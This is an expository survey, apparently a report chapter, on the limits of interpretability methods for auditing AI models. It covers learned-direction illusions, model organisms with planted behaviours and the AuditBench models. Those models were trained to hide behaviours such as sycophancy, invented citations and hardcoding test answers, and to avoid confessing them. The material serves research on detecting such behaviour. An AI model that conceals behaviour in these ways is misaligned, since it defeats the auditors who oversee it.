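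The circuit researchers find also depends on the size of the components they use. In the five models that *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) covers, circuits built from large components, such as whole layers, were much the same for every example of a task, but disabling those components damaged unrelated tasks about as much as the task itself. Circuits made of individual neurons were specific to a task but varied from one example to another. A researcher can therefore make a circuit look stable by choosing large components, or specific by choosing neurons.

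The method researchers use to disable components can alone determine the result. In Yavuz's capital questions, setting the neurons to zero made them look important, while replacing their values with those from other questions made them look irrelevant. Both results are correct, but only comparing them shows that the neurons carry a general signal.

### The dispute over learned directions

A network may store a value in a direction, a weighted combination of many neurons, instead of in one neuron. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for such directions. It trains a direction until copying the activations along it from one run to another changes the output in the way the proposed algorithm predicts. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that the search can succeed even when the network doesn't normally use the direction.

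They illustrate this with a network that takes a number x and computes three hidden values, (x, 0, x). Its output is twice the second value plus the third, so the output equals x. The third value carries x to the output. The first also equals x, but the output doesn't use it. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0.

Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and copies in activations from a run on 5, along a direction that combines the first two values equally. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. The direction seems to carry the input because the swap works perfectly, but it works only by giving the second value a number it never has in a normal run.

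Makelov and colleagues report the same effect in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. They copied activations between prompts that mention the two names in opposite orders, to try to make the model choose the wrong name. They did this in the residual stream, the running total to which all the layers add their outputs, and in one MLP layer, which processes each position in a text separately. Earlier work had found that this MLP layer contributed little to the task.

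| Activations copied | Average fall in preference for the right name | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without the part that nothing reads | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part that has little effect | 127.5% | 63.1% |

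If the model used a direction, removing the part of it that no later component reads should make little difference. In the MLP layer, removing that part eliminated most of the effect, which Makelov and colleagues call an interpretability illusion. They accept the direction in the residual stream as faithful because most of its effect remained.

Some of the researchers who developed DAS disagreed. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) consider these results facts about how networks spread information across neurons, not an illusion. They also argue that the test would reject a direction that everyone accepts. In the toy network, they took the direction of the third hidden value and removed the part that doesn't affect the output. By their calculation, copying along the remaining part gave 1.8 instead of 5.

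That result depends on how they did the copying. The remaining vector is shorter than the original, and they used it without rescaling it to length 1. Copying along the line that the vector spans, as Makelov and colleagues describe, requires rescaling and gives 5. But their illusory direction also gives 5 this way, so in this network the test can't distinguish a faithful direction from an illusory one. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in the toy network, because a different choice of axes swaps the directions' roles.

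Wu and colleagues make a better argument about GPT-2. The learned direction in the MLP layer changed only 4.2% of answers, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They also point out that the preference measure can exaggerate small effects. If the model's probability for the right name fell from 50.5% to 50.25%, that would count as a fall of about 50%, though the model would still give the same answer.

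Makelov and colleagues defended the preference measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one signal. One component that halves the preference may not change the answer, but three such components together would.

Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment and got similar accuracies, about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP layer. The two groups agree on the results, but whether the MLP direction counts as a finding depends on the metric. A researcher who trained the direction and reported only the fall in preference would seem to have found something in the MLP layer, even though copying all of that layer's activations has a slight opposite effect.

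More recent work suggests that the problem isn't limited to dormant pathways. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, show that if researchers divide a network's state into perpendicular parts, the effects of copying each part add up to approximately the effect of copying the whole state. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. In the MLP layer, where the direction has an effect of 46.7% and the whole layer has an effect of roughly −8%, the rest would have an effect of about −55%. The direction that Makelov and colleagues accept as faithful also has a larger effect than the whole residual stream, by 17 percentage points.

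Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute most of this excess to how researchers train the direction. The usual objective keeps rewarding a bigger effect, so training selects directions whose effect is greater than anything the network normally produces. They tested the last state before the output in 14 models, where copying the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole input. With the usual objective, DAS far exceeded this effect. When they changed only the objective, to match the network's own effect, most of the excess disappeared.

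This supports the warning by Makelov and colleagues that a successful swap doesn't prove that the network uses a direction, though it doesn't show that a dormant pathway is always the reason. Auditors can also ask for a simple comparison with copying the whole state, which requires no training and so leaves less room for selection.

### Explanations that only predict and control

Wu and colleagues defend DAS partly because its directions let researchers predict and control what a model does. On this pragmatic view, having several explanations doesn't matter much as long as they work. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* compares this to classical mechanics, which has two standard formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian. They describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions, and physicists use whichever is convenient.

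The comparison works only if the explanations agree on every case that matters. Two circuits with zero error on the test prompts may give different outputs on new ones. Choosing the simplest circuit might not help, since it may have only one component fewer than a completely different circuit. A stricter standard would require researchers to show that each component they leave out doesn't affect the behaviour.

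The pragmatic view is reasonable when a developer only claims to control a model. If they use a direction to stop a chatbot from insulting people, they need to show that the intervention works on new prompts and doesn't cause other problems. Whether the chatbot normally uses that direction matters little. But if they cite a circuit as evidence that a loan model ignores gender, they are claiming something about what the model normally computes, and another circuit with the same error could show that the claim is false.

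## How the choice of test model changes an interpretability result

Researchers need to check that an interpretability method works before auditors rely on it. They test it on model organisms, which are models in which they have planted a behaviour, so they know what the method should find. Deployed models are harder to use for this because nobody knows for certain what hidden behaviours they have.

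Researchers choose the model organism, and they can plant the same behaviour in many ways, some of which leave much clearer traces than others. When a developer cites a method's success on a model organism, that success depends partly on how someone trained the organism.

### How researchers plant a behaviour

Most model organisms begin as finished chat models, which researchers fine-tune on a small dataset about the behaviour. The studies below use three kinds of training data:

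- conversations in which an assistant shows the behaviour (transcript distillation)
- invented texts, such as news articles, that describe or imply the behaviour (synthetic document fine-tuning)
- pairs of responses to the same prompt, from which the model learns to prefer the one with the behaviour (direct preference optimisation, or DPO)

Training this narrow can leave an obvious trace in a model's activations. Minder and colleagues compared the activations of model organisms with those of the original models and averaged the differences. When they amplified the average difference while an organism generated text, the text often revealed the planted behaviour. A real model might learn a harmful behaviour from a tiny part of a huge, varied dataset, which might not leave such a clear trace. A method that relies on the trace could therefore work well on model organisms and fail on the models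 that auditors care about.

### One behaviour trained in seven ways

To measure how much the training method matters, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained 61 model organisms with three harmless behaviours. They started from OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, each with about a billion parameters. The table shows how often OLMo displayed each behaviour on prompts that should trigger it.

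| Planted behaviour | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Gives false advice on baking cakes, such as using an oven at 450°F | 3% | 23–31% |
| Favours Italian dishes when discussing food | 3% | 9–15% |
| Mentions submarines when discussing military subjects | 21% | 75–81% |

Six of the seven training methods were transcript distillation, synthetic documents and DPO, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. For OLMo, these runs started from the finished model and used 224 to 13,504 examples. For the seventh method, integrated DPO, Szablewski and colleagues repeated OLMo's original preference training from an earlier version of the model, with the behaviour planted in less than 2.5% of about 378,000 response pairs. This is closer to how a model might acquire an unintended preference. For Gemma, they added a similar stage of preference training to the finished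 model.

An organism that shows its behaviour more often is probably easier to detect, whatever the training method. Szablewski and colleagues therefore adjusted the training until the different versions of each behaviour appeared about equally often. They also gave ordinary outputs to a language model, without telling it the behaviour, to see whether it could guess. It did moderately well on the OLMo submarine organisms trained on synthetic documents, so they excluded all submarine organisms trained this way from their main results.

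### How the auditing methods work

An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. Szablewski and colleagues ran each organism and its original model on 20 prompts unrelated to the organism's behaviour, and gave the oracle the differences between the two models' activations. Another language model read the oracle's descriptions and guessed the behaviour. The score is the share of verdicts in which judges marked the guess correct.

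Steering means adding a fixed set of numbers to a model's activations while it writes. Here the numbers were the average difference in activations between the organism and the original model over 10,000 conversations. A language model compared steered with unsteered text to guess the behaviour, and a judge rated the guess from 1 to 5.

The logit lens converts activations from one layer into probabilities for tokens (words or parts of words), as if that layer were the last. Researchers can apply it to the difference in activations to see which words the training made more prominent. A judge who knows the behaviour decides which words are relevant, and the score at each position is the sum of their probabilities. If "submarine" has a probability of 0.3 and "torpedo" has 0.1, the score is 0.4. A high score means that the evidence is present, but an auditor who doesn't already know the behaviour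 might not recognise it. Szablewski and colleagues also used the Jacobian lens, a variant that corrects for differences between layers and gives the same result as the logit lens on the last layer.

They tested sparse autoencoders only on Gemma, by counting how many of the most active features had labels related to the behaviour. They also ran a null test, scoring organisms for a behaviour they lacked. Only one of 12 organisms scored above the null level (0.062 against 0.057), so they left this method out of their main results. They used only one ready-made feature dictionary, from one layer, and another might have done better.

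### How far the scores moved

The logit-lens scores for the OLMo submarine organisms show how much the training method can matter. Szablewski and colleagues number OLMo's 16 layers from 0 to 15.

| Training method | How often the organism mentions submarines | Score at layer 14 | Score at layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 80.5% | 0.012 | 0.034 |
| DPO with unrelated data | 77.5% | 0.073 | 0.095 |
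| DPO alone | 74.9% | 0.101 | 0.208 |
| Transcripts with unrelated data | 76.6% | 0.008 | 0.162 |
| Transcripts alone | 75.2% | 0.003 | 0.687 |

The organisms mention submarines at rates within six percentage points of each other, but at layer 15 the highest logit lens score is 20 times the lowest, and the organism that mentions submarines most often has the lowest score. A researcher who had trained organisms only on transcripts would report that the logit lens works very well, while one who had used integrated DPO would be much less impressed.

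The ranking of the training methods also changes between behaviours. Training on synthetic documents gave the highest logit-lens scores for cake baking (0.021 and 0.024), but scores of at most about 0.001 for Italian food.

Integrated DPO came closest to giving a consistent result. With activation oracles and steering, its organisms had essentially the lowest or second-lowest score for every behaviour and both base models. The oracles averaged 10.8% on these organisms, compared with 41.1% on all the trained organisms. Szablewski and colleagues mention an exception, the logit lens on Italian food, where integrated DPO had the highest score, 0.024. But that score came from layer 7, where they also report that no reading for this behaviour exceeded the null level, so the exception may be noise.

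Szablewski and colleagues found a way to make hard-to-read organisms that takes fewer resources. They trained a fresh "student" model on responses written by an organism built on the other base model. When that organism had learned its behaviour through DPO, the oracles' average score on the student was only 5.6%. The researchers suggest that the original fine-tuning data has an unnatural style that leaves a trace, and that the student learns from more ordinary text. They didn't test this explanation, and students of models that had only been instructed to show the behaviour were often easy to read. Some of those students also showed the behaviour in unrelated conversations, which would make them easier to detect.

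Adding unrelated data didn't reliably hide the behaviour. In eight comparisons using activation oracles on OLMo organisms, it substantially lowered the score in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Minder and colleagues had earlier found that adding even one part unrelated data to ten parts relevant data reliably made organisms harder to read.

Matching behavioural strength could explain part of this disagreement. To train cake-baking organisms of about equal strength with DPO, Szablewski and colleagues used 2,688 relevant examples without unrelated data and about 6,750 with it. The extra examples may have restored some of the trace that dilution removed. In an experiment that didn't match strength, dilution could make an organism harder to interpret just by weakening the behaviour. The unrelated data was also less varied than intended, because about 36% of its source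 dataset was duplicates.

Access to the original model made a much larger difference. For the submarine organism trained on transcripts alone, the logit lens at layer 15 gave a score of 0.687 when applied to the difference between the organism's activations and the original model's, and 0.000012 when applied to the organism's activations alone. An outside auditor may have no original model to compare with. A developer usually has earlier versions, but if an earlier version already has the behaviour, subtracting its activations could hide the behaviour.

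Submarine organisms trained on entirely synthetic conversations were generally harder to read than those trained on rewritten real ones. Changing from OLMo to Gemma sometimes changed the ranking of the training methods.

By contrast, the order of the training examples had little effect. When Szablewski and colleagues repeated all seven cake-baking runs with two other orderings, the scores varied much less than they did between training methods, which suggests that the differences between methods aren't just luck. However, cake baking was generally the hardest behaviour to read, and scores close to zero have little room to vary.

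### Taking the best layer

For each organism, Szablewski and colleagues report the highest score from two layers for activation oracles and from three layers for the other main methods. Taking the highest score is also a selection step. If three layers were equally informative and their scores had independent, normally distributed errors, the highest would be too high by 0.85 standard errors on average, compared with 0.56 for two layers. Szablewski and colleagues note that their confidence intervals for the oracles don't account for the choice of layer.

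This bias is small compared with a 20-fold difference between organisms. The researchers chose the layer after scoring it against the known behaviour, which is a bigger problem for an auditor. Steering worked much better at the middle layer for Italian food and at later layers for submarines, so no single layer was best for both. An auditor could examine every layer, but would then have to decide which of several conflicting guesses to believe.

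The choice of layer can also reverse a comparison. The submarine organism trained on transcripts alone was the hardest of the five to read with the logit lens at layer 14 and the easiest at layer 15.

### What equal strength leaves out

Two model organisms can show a behaviour equally often and still differ in other ways that affect an audit. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) describe two cake-baking organisms that give false baking advice at the same rate. One answers ordinary questions normally, while the other repeats itself and loses coherence. The logit lens shows baking-related words more often in the one that answers normally.

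Wang and colleagues propose checking that an organism has kept its general knowledge and its ability to chat, and that its reasoning and activations still look natural. For reasoning, they test whether a language model can tell the organism's solutions to maths problems from the original model's. The organism passes if the language model does no better than chance.

They applied these checks to 19 OLMo organisms from the lottery study. Logit-lens scores correlated with general knowledge (0.76), chat quality (0.61) and natural reasoning (0.58), so the planted behaviour tended to be easier to read in less damaged organisms. This seems to conflict with the worry that crude training makes organisms too easy to read.

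One possible reason is that the 19 organisms cover all three behaviours, so part of the correlation could come from differences between the behaviours. The submarine behaviour was far easier to read with the logit lens than the cake-baking one, and it usually took fewer training examples, so those organisms may also have been damaged less. The correlation is also for logit lens results, while integrated DPO made organisms harder to read most consistently with activation oracles and steering.

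To limit the damage, Wang and colleagues recommend using DPO instead of ordinary fine-tuning, and not adding chat data without checking its effects. They also recommend merging the organism with the original model by averaging their weights:

merged weights = (1 − q) · original weights + q · organism weights

Setting q = 1 gives the organism, and q = 0 gives the original model. Values in between preserve more of the original model's abilities but can weaken the planted behaviour, so anyone comparing merged organisms still needs to match the strength of that behaviour.

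They also trained organisms with three biases that a medical model might acquire in practice, such as diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women. As before, DPO kept the organisms closer to the original model, and an auditing agent's success in finding the bias varied with the results of the checks.

These checks are useful, but using them to choose organisms could introduce another selection effect. The check for natural activations measures how clearly the differences in activations between the organism and the original model reveal the planted behaviour. A researcher who rejects organisms that fail this check therefore rejects the ones on which methods based on activation differences work best. This is fair only if real models with harmful behaviours lack such revealing differences. An organism that resembles the original model is also not necessarily realistic, because a real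 model that learned to deceive people might have changed in many other ways during training.

### Tools that work on one kind of organism

The lottery study used small models with harmless behaviours. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion parameters, and 14 behaviours that are more worrying, including flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

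The 56 test models cover 14 behaviours, each planted in two ways and hidden in two ways. Each behaviour was planted using either transcripts or synthetic documents. The models were then trained not to confess to it, using either ordinary fine-tuning on examples of good concealment or Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which also penalises examples of confession.

The investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the test model, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it also had one other tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each set-up 16 times on each model. Human teams can't repeat a blind audit like this once they know the answer. A success could include nine wrong guesses, so the success rate doesn't show how often a particular guess was right.

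With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another language model to write many text openings and had the audited model continue them outside the chat format. But the tool's success depended heavily on how the behaviour had been planted. On models trained on synthetic documents, it succeeded in 86.6% of runs after ordinary concealment training and 82.6% after KTO. Its average on models trained on transcripts must have been about 31%, given the overall 58.0%.

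A benchmark of only the document-trained models would therefore have put this tool's success rate at about 85%. The tool probably works well on these models because they were trained on plain text, and it gets them to produce more of it. Their training documents were invented reports of evaluations in which researchers had observed the hidden behaviour. Having a model continue a document is a good way to recover such descriptions, but a real model may never have been trained on a description of its own fault.

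Tools that use a model's internals also did best on the document-trained models. After ordinary concealment training, five such tools averaged a 46.9% success rate on these models, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On transcript-trained models with the same concealment training, the tools changed the success rate by only about one point. After KTO, they lowered it by 3.5 points on document-trained models and 3.8 points on transcript-trained ones. On transcript-trained models with KTO, the hardest group, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points.

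A tool can do harm by distracting the agent. For example, steering a model towards honesty often made it admit to faults it didn't have, which the agent then investigated. With this tool, the agent succeeded in only 22.3% of runs. The agent could also fail to use helpful evidence. On a model that cheats at programming tasks by hardcoding test answers, the sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of programming problems, but the agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and code.

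The sparse autoencoder results also show how a single success can mislead. One document-trained model was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The agent identified this in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight of 16 with the autoencoder, but across all the models the autoencoder helped little. Sheshadri and colleagues report both results, and that other tools did better on the same model, but someone promoting autoencoders could report only the improvement from one run to eight.

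This model was also one of 12 that Sheshadri and colleagues had used to develop their tools, including the filter that decides which autoencoder features the agent sees. Success on it is therefore weaker evidence than success on a model they hadn't used. None of the 12 had undergone KTO, which may partly explain why the tools did worse on models that had.

### Models that explain themselves badly

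An auditor can also ask a model why it made a decision. If the answer is honest, a tool that examines activations may add nothing, and a test that doesn't include asking the model could credit the tool with information the answer would have provided. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls this the elicitation confounder and presents a test designed to control for it.

The experiment used 720 copies of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, each fine-tuned to make yes-or-no decisions from ten pieces of information. Each copy followed a hidden rule that used one to four of those pieces. In one scenario, the model decides whether to violate a safety policy, and its rule might depend on the level of oversight, whether logging is on and the estimated risk.

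Some of the models learned to explain their true rule, some learned to explain a false rule based on other information, and the rest had no training in explanation. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict 90 more, with either no extra help, the start of the model's explanation, or the output of one interpretability tool.

Zhong and colleagues also derive a limit on how much a tool can help. Let D be the decisions the agent has seen, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new case and Y the model's decision on it. If the agent makes the best possible use of what it has, then

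accuracy with the tool − accuracy without it ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

I is the information that the tool's output adds about the decision, beyond what the agent already has. If a tool adds 0.02 nats (about 0.03 bits), it can raise accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. If the explanation already reveals the rule, I is zero and the tool can't help.

The results fitted this reasoning. When models explained themselves honestly, asking them worked at least as well as any tool. When explanations were false or missing, gradient-based tools raised accuracy by 3 to 5 points. These tools estimate how much a small change to each input would change the decision. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. According to Zhong and colleagues, the outputs of these three methods mostly reflected the information in the prompt and its values, not which information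 the model used to decide.

The models without explanation training may be a poor substitute for models that conceal their reasons. Wang and colleagues examined 80 of them and found that the training had damaged their ability to chat and reason naturally. Such a model might produce nothing when asked for a reason, because it had learned to answer only "yes" or "no". Retraining the models with DPO, using the same hidden rules, repaired most of the damage. The logit lens became more useful mainly on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. This analysis compares two versions of models with the same rule, so differences between behaviours are a weaker explanation for its result than for the correlation among the lottery organisms.

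### Why the studies disagree

The logit lens seems to vary in usefulness across the three test suites. It could reveal the submarine behaviour very clearly, but it helped little in the tests by Sheshadri and colleagues and by Zhong and colleagues. One difference is that Szablewski and colleagues used the original model for their main results, whereas the logit-lens tool in AuditBench used only the audited model's activations. The lottery organisms were also very hard to read from the audited model's activations alone.

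The tasks also differ. If the word "submarine" keeps appearing in activations on unrelated prompts, that is a strong clue that the model tends toward that subject. But in Zhong and colleagues' test, every prompt contains the word "logging", so finding it in the activations doesn't show whether the decision depends on it. A method could be good at finding the subject a model tends toward and bad at finding the rule behind a decision.

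The studies also differ on models trained on synthetic documents. Sheshadri and colleagues found them the easiest to audit, while in the lottery study the result depended on the behaviour and the method. The documents in AuditBench described the behaviour outright, while those in the lottery study implied it in texts such as advertisements and résumés. Szablewski and colleagues also excluded the document-trained submarine organisms, some of the easiest cases, because their ordinary outputs revealed too much.

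Other differences make it hard to isolate the effect of the documents. Sheshadri and colleagues checked that every model showed its behaviour, but didn't match the strength of the behaviour across models. Half of their transcripts were ordinary conversations, but they added no ordinary text to the documents. The document-trained models also confessed more readily, even after concealment training. Sheshadri and colleagues' models had about 70 times as many parameters as the lottery organisms, so some of the disagreement may come from size.

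Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each method on organisms trained in many different ways, matching the strength of the behaviour and giving little weight to any single result. This would make it harder for a method to score well by luck but, as with the explanation methods in genomics, it helps only if researchers publish every result. A developer who relies on a method in an audit should therefore report every organism they tried it on, and whether the investigator had the original model for comparison. If the auditor won't have that model, the relevant scores are those from tests without it, even if they are much lower.

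## Whether findings from simpler models hold in large networks

The organisms in the lottery study had about a billion parameters, and the networks in which researchers could count every circuit had only a few neurons per layer. Auditors have to assess much larger models. A developer who applies a finding from a simpler model to a large network may be making any of these inferences:

- from a simplified description of a network to the network itself
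- from a small network to a larger one
- from simple models, such as short decision trees, whose near-equivalents a program can list in full, to networks whose near-equivalents researchers can only sample

Each of these can fail when the others hold, and each needs its own evidence.

### From a simplified description to the full network

Researchers often simplify a network's activations before interpreting them. They may keep only the few directions in which the activations vary most (dimensionality reduction), or sort the activations into groups and replace each one with its group's average (clustering). If the network still gives the same answers, they conclude that the simplification kept what matters. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this agreement holds on unfamiliar inputs.

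They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to complete sequences of brackets. Each closing bracket has to match the most recent one that is still open, so "( [ ]" can only close with ")". The training data had 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The network's second attention head found the matching bracket by comparing a "query" from the current position with a "key" from each earlier one. Friedman and colleagues simplified these queries and keys, using 1,000 training sequences to choose the directions or groups. They then compared the simplified and original networks on sequences of different kinds:

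- seen structures, which repeat a pattern of opening and closing from the training data with different bracket types
- unseen structures, whose pattern did not occur in training
- unseen depths, with brackets nested more deeply than in training

The original network was perfect on seen structures, nearly perfect on unseen ones and about 75% accurate on unseen depths. A simplified version that kept only four of the 32 dimensions in the queries and keys gave the same answers as the original almost 100% of the time on seen structures, but its answers differed considerably on unseen ones. An analyst who had studied only the simplified network would have underestimated how well the original handled unseen structures.

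The sequences with seen structures were also shorter, so length could explain some of this. Friedman and colleagues therefore tested short unseen structures separately, and the simplified networks made errors on those too. In these errors, they typically attended to a position an even number of places from the correct one. One of the strongest patterns in the queries and keys was whether the nesting depth was odd or even. The simplification kept that pattern, which was nearly enough for sequences with seen structures, but lost some of the finer detail about depth.

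A simplification can also make a network look better than it is. An attention head normally spreads its attention over several positions. Friedman and colleagues made each head read only the highest-scoring position, a change that doesn't depend on any data. The altered network matched the original on every test except unseen nesting depths, where it was slightly more accurate. The original sometimes gave its highest score to the right bracket but also attended to others, which led it to the wrong answer. An auditor who relied on the altered version would overestimate how well the original handles deep nesting.

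Friedman and colleagues repeated the test with larger networks that predict the next character of Java code, simplifying one attention head at a time. The simplified networks' predictions consistently matched the originals' less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go, which weren't in the training data, than on Java. The largest drop came from simplifying a head that seems to help copy words from earlier in the text. On repeated words that the original predicted correctly, the simplified network's predictions matched 75% of the time in Java and as little as 61% of the time in unseen languages.

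An auditor might have rejected that simplification anyway, because it already failed on a quarter of the Java cases. The bracket result is more worrying, because an auditor who saw nearly 100% agreement on familiar inputs would have had no warning of what would happen on unfamiliar ones.

The gap was not discernible on Java code with deeper nesting, perhaps because human-written code contains other clues about which bracket comes next. On a third dataset, where a network turns simple instructions into commands, there was no gap for a new verb and a small one for longer sequences. All of these networks were small, and Friedman and colleagues note that simplifying a whole circuit at once might have larger effects than simplifying one head.

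### Whether the same algorithm recurs

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) lists five things researchers could mean when they say that a larger model has "the same" circuit as a small one: the components do the same job, sit in similar positions, develop at a similar point in training, connect to other components in similar ways, or occupy a similar region of the space of weights or activations. Trott argues that only the first is strictly necessary. An auditor who wants to monitor a particular component also needs to know its position.

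The main evidence that algorithms recur comes from Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They traced circuits in Pythia, a family of language models with 154 saved versions of each size. Their analysis covered models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training, and they looked most closely at the task of ending a sentence with the right name.

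The models solve this in steps. Some heads detect that one of the names has appeared twice, others pass on this information, and "name-mover" heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it. To check whether a model still worked this way, Tigges and colleagues calculated a score for each step:

score = effect of disabling the heads responsible for the step / effect of disabling everything that could feed into it

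The scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that produce the answer. They were stable through training and were also high in the larger models. Heads with the relevant functions tended to appear after a similar amount of training regardless of model size, and name-mover heads formed after 2 to 8 billion tokens.

The algorithm in the model with 160 million parameters didn't use one type of head that the larger models did. Larger models also tended to have circuits with more components, and the correlation between model size and number of components ranged from 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task. A score of 50% leaves half the effect unexplained, so two models could share these steps and differ in much of the rest.

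A component can have the opposite effect in another model family. "Copy suppression" heads reduce the probability of words that have already appeared. In the circuit that researchers originally described in GPT-2, these heads made the right name less likely, but Tigges and colleagues found that they helped Pythia by making the wrong name less likely. An auditor who recognised these heads in Pythia and assumed they worked as in GPT-2 would get the direction of their effect wrong.

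Small networks don't always learn the same algorithm for a task either. Friedman and colleagues cite work in which small models learned qualitatively different ways to do modular addition, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock.

Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that even small models can do and looked for components that earlier researchers had described. These were sensible choices for tracing circuits across model sizes, but they favour mechanisms that are likely to recur. They warn that harder tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms. This matters for audits because a small model may be incapable of the behaviour that worries an auditor, such as planning a deception over many steps, in which case it has no mechanism to compare with the large model's.

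### Whether it recurs in the same place

Even within one model, a component's function can change during training. In the 160-million-parameter Pythia, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. The main "successor" head, which helps the model continue sequences such as numbers, lost that function towards the end of training, just as a head six layers later became more active in it. The model's performance on the tasks stayed much the same. An auditor who kept monitoring the original head would have missed the change.

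Trott looked for heads that attend to the preceding token in nine training runs of each of four Pythia models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. These heads developed at similar times, after about 2 billion tokens. A single curve over training accounted for 95% of the variation in how strongly each model's best head attended to the preceding token. The positions of these heads varied much more. In the smallest model, they tended to form in either layer 3 or layer 4, and positions agreed even less between models of different sizes.

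The best heads in larger models had higher scores. Some of this difference may be a selection effect, because larger models have more heads and Trott used the highest score from each model. He also measured only where the heads attend, so his results don't show that the heads do the same job in every model. He chose to study these heads partly because he expected even small models to have them.

The method used to find circuits can also make their locations look more alike than they are. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, two methods applied to the same task and model produced circuits with an average Jaccard index of 0.23, while one of those methods applied to two different tasks produced circuits with an average index of 0.56. If a developer finds similar circuits in a small and a large model, part of the similarity may therefore come from the method's tendency to select certain components.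 To rule this out, the developer could check that circuits for the same task are more alike across the two models than circuits for unrelated tasks.

The same study also found that in a model with a billion parameters, the circuits for individual examples of a task shared the most components within the first 32 billion tokens of training, and shared fewer as training continued. This doesn't contradict the stable algorithm in Pythia, because a model can carry out the same steps with different components on different examples. But a circuit studied early in training can look more consistent across examples than it will be in the finished model.

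### Whether features recur

Recurrence is harder to establish for sparse autoencoders because training the autoencoder adds its own randomness. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same language model and data, changing only the autoencoder's random seed. For autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared across different seeds.

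In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 with different seeds and 16,384 features each. For every feature in one autoencoder, they measured the share of the other 95 that contained a similar feature, which averaged about 75%. About 52% of the features were "stable", meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other autoencoders, and about 10% were "unstable", meaning they reappeared in at most 5%. Training for longer didn't remove the unstable features, and about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

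The two studies used different language models and dictionary sizes, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. The number of stable features also depends on how "similar" is defined. Gerasimov and colleagues required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means two directions are identical and 0 means they are perpendicular. At 0.7, the angle between them is about 46 degrees, and only 49% of one feature's squared length lies along the other. A stricter rule gave fewer stable features.

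Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and the language model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features more often responded to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the individual unstable features differed from seed to seed, but together they covered much the same region of activation space. In the same way, two surveyors could divide one field with grids that point in different directions. A developer might then be justified in claiming that a network represents something within that region, but not that one particular feature is the network's own unit for it.

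A developer can make features more stable by choosing another type of autoencoder, but may lose accuracy. In the same GPT-2 setting, about 81% of an older design's features were stable and almost none were unstable, but it explained 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for the main design. An auditor who sees only the stability figure would miss this trade-off.

These experiments are an easy test of whether features recur, because the language model stayed the same. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work that matches features across different model architectures, but finding some matches doesn't show that most features have one. A numbered feature from a small model may not have an exact counterpart even in a second autoencoder trained on the same model, so an auditor shouldn't expect it to have one in a large model.

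### From models a program can list to models it can only sample

The range of a feature's importance across near-equivalent models is easiest to interpret when a program can list them all. For short decision trees that ask yes-or-no questions, the number of possible trees is finite. Let N(h, d) be the number of trees that ask at most h questions in a row, chosen from d features without repeating one along a path. A tree can be a single decision, approve or refuse, or it can start with one of the d questions and continue with a smaller tree on each side:

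N(0, d) = 2

N(h, d) = 2 + d · N(h − 1, d − 1)²

With ten features, there are 42 trees with at most one question in a row, 14,442 with at most two, and about 1.1 billion with at most three. Checking every tree soon becomes impractical, so a program must rule out many at once.

One way is to penalise long trees. Suppose a tree's loss is its error rate plus 0.01 for each leaf (an end point where it makes a decision), the best tree has a loss of 0.20 and the tolerance is 0.01. The cut-off is then 0.21, which excludes any tree with more than 21 leaves. Now suppose the program has fixed three leaves of an unfinished tree, and those leaves misclassify applicants who make up 19% of the dataset. The tree's loss is at least 0.19 + 0.03 = 0.22, which is above the cut-off. Nothing added elsewhere in the tree can reduce it, so the program can discard every tree with those three leaves without building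 any of them.

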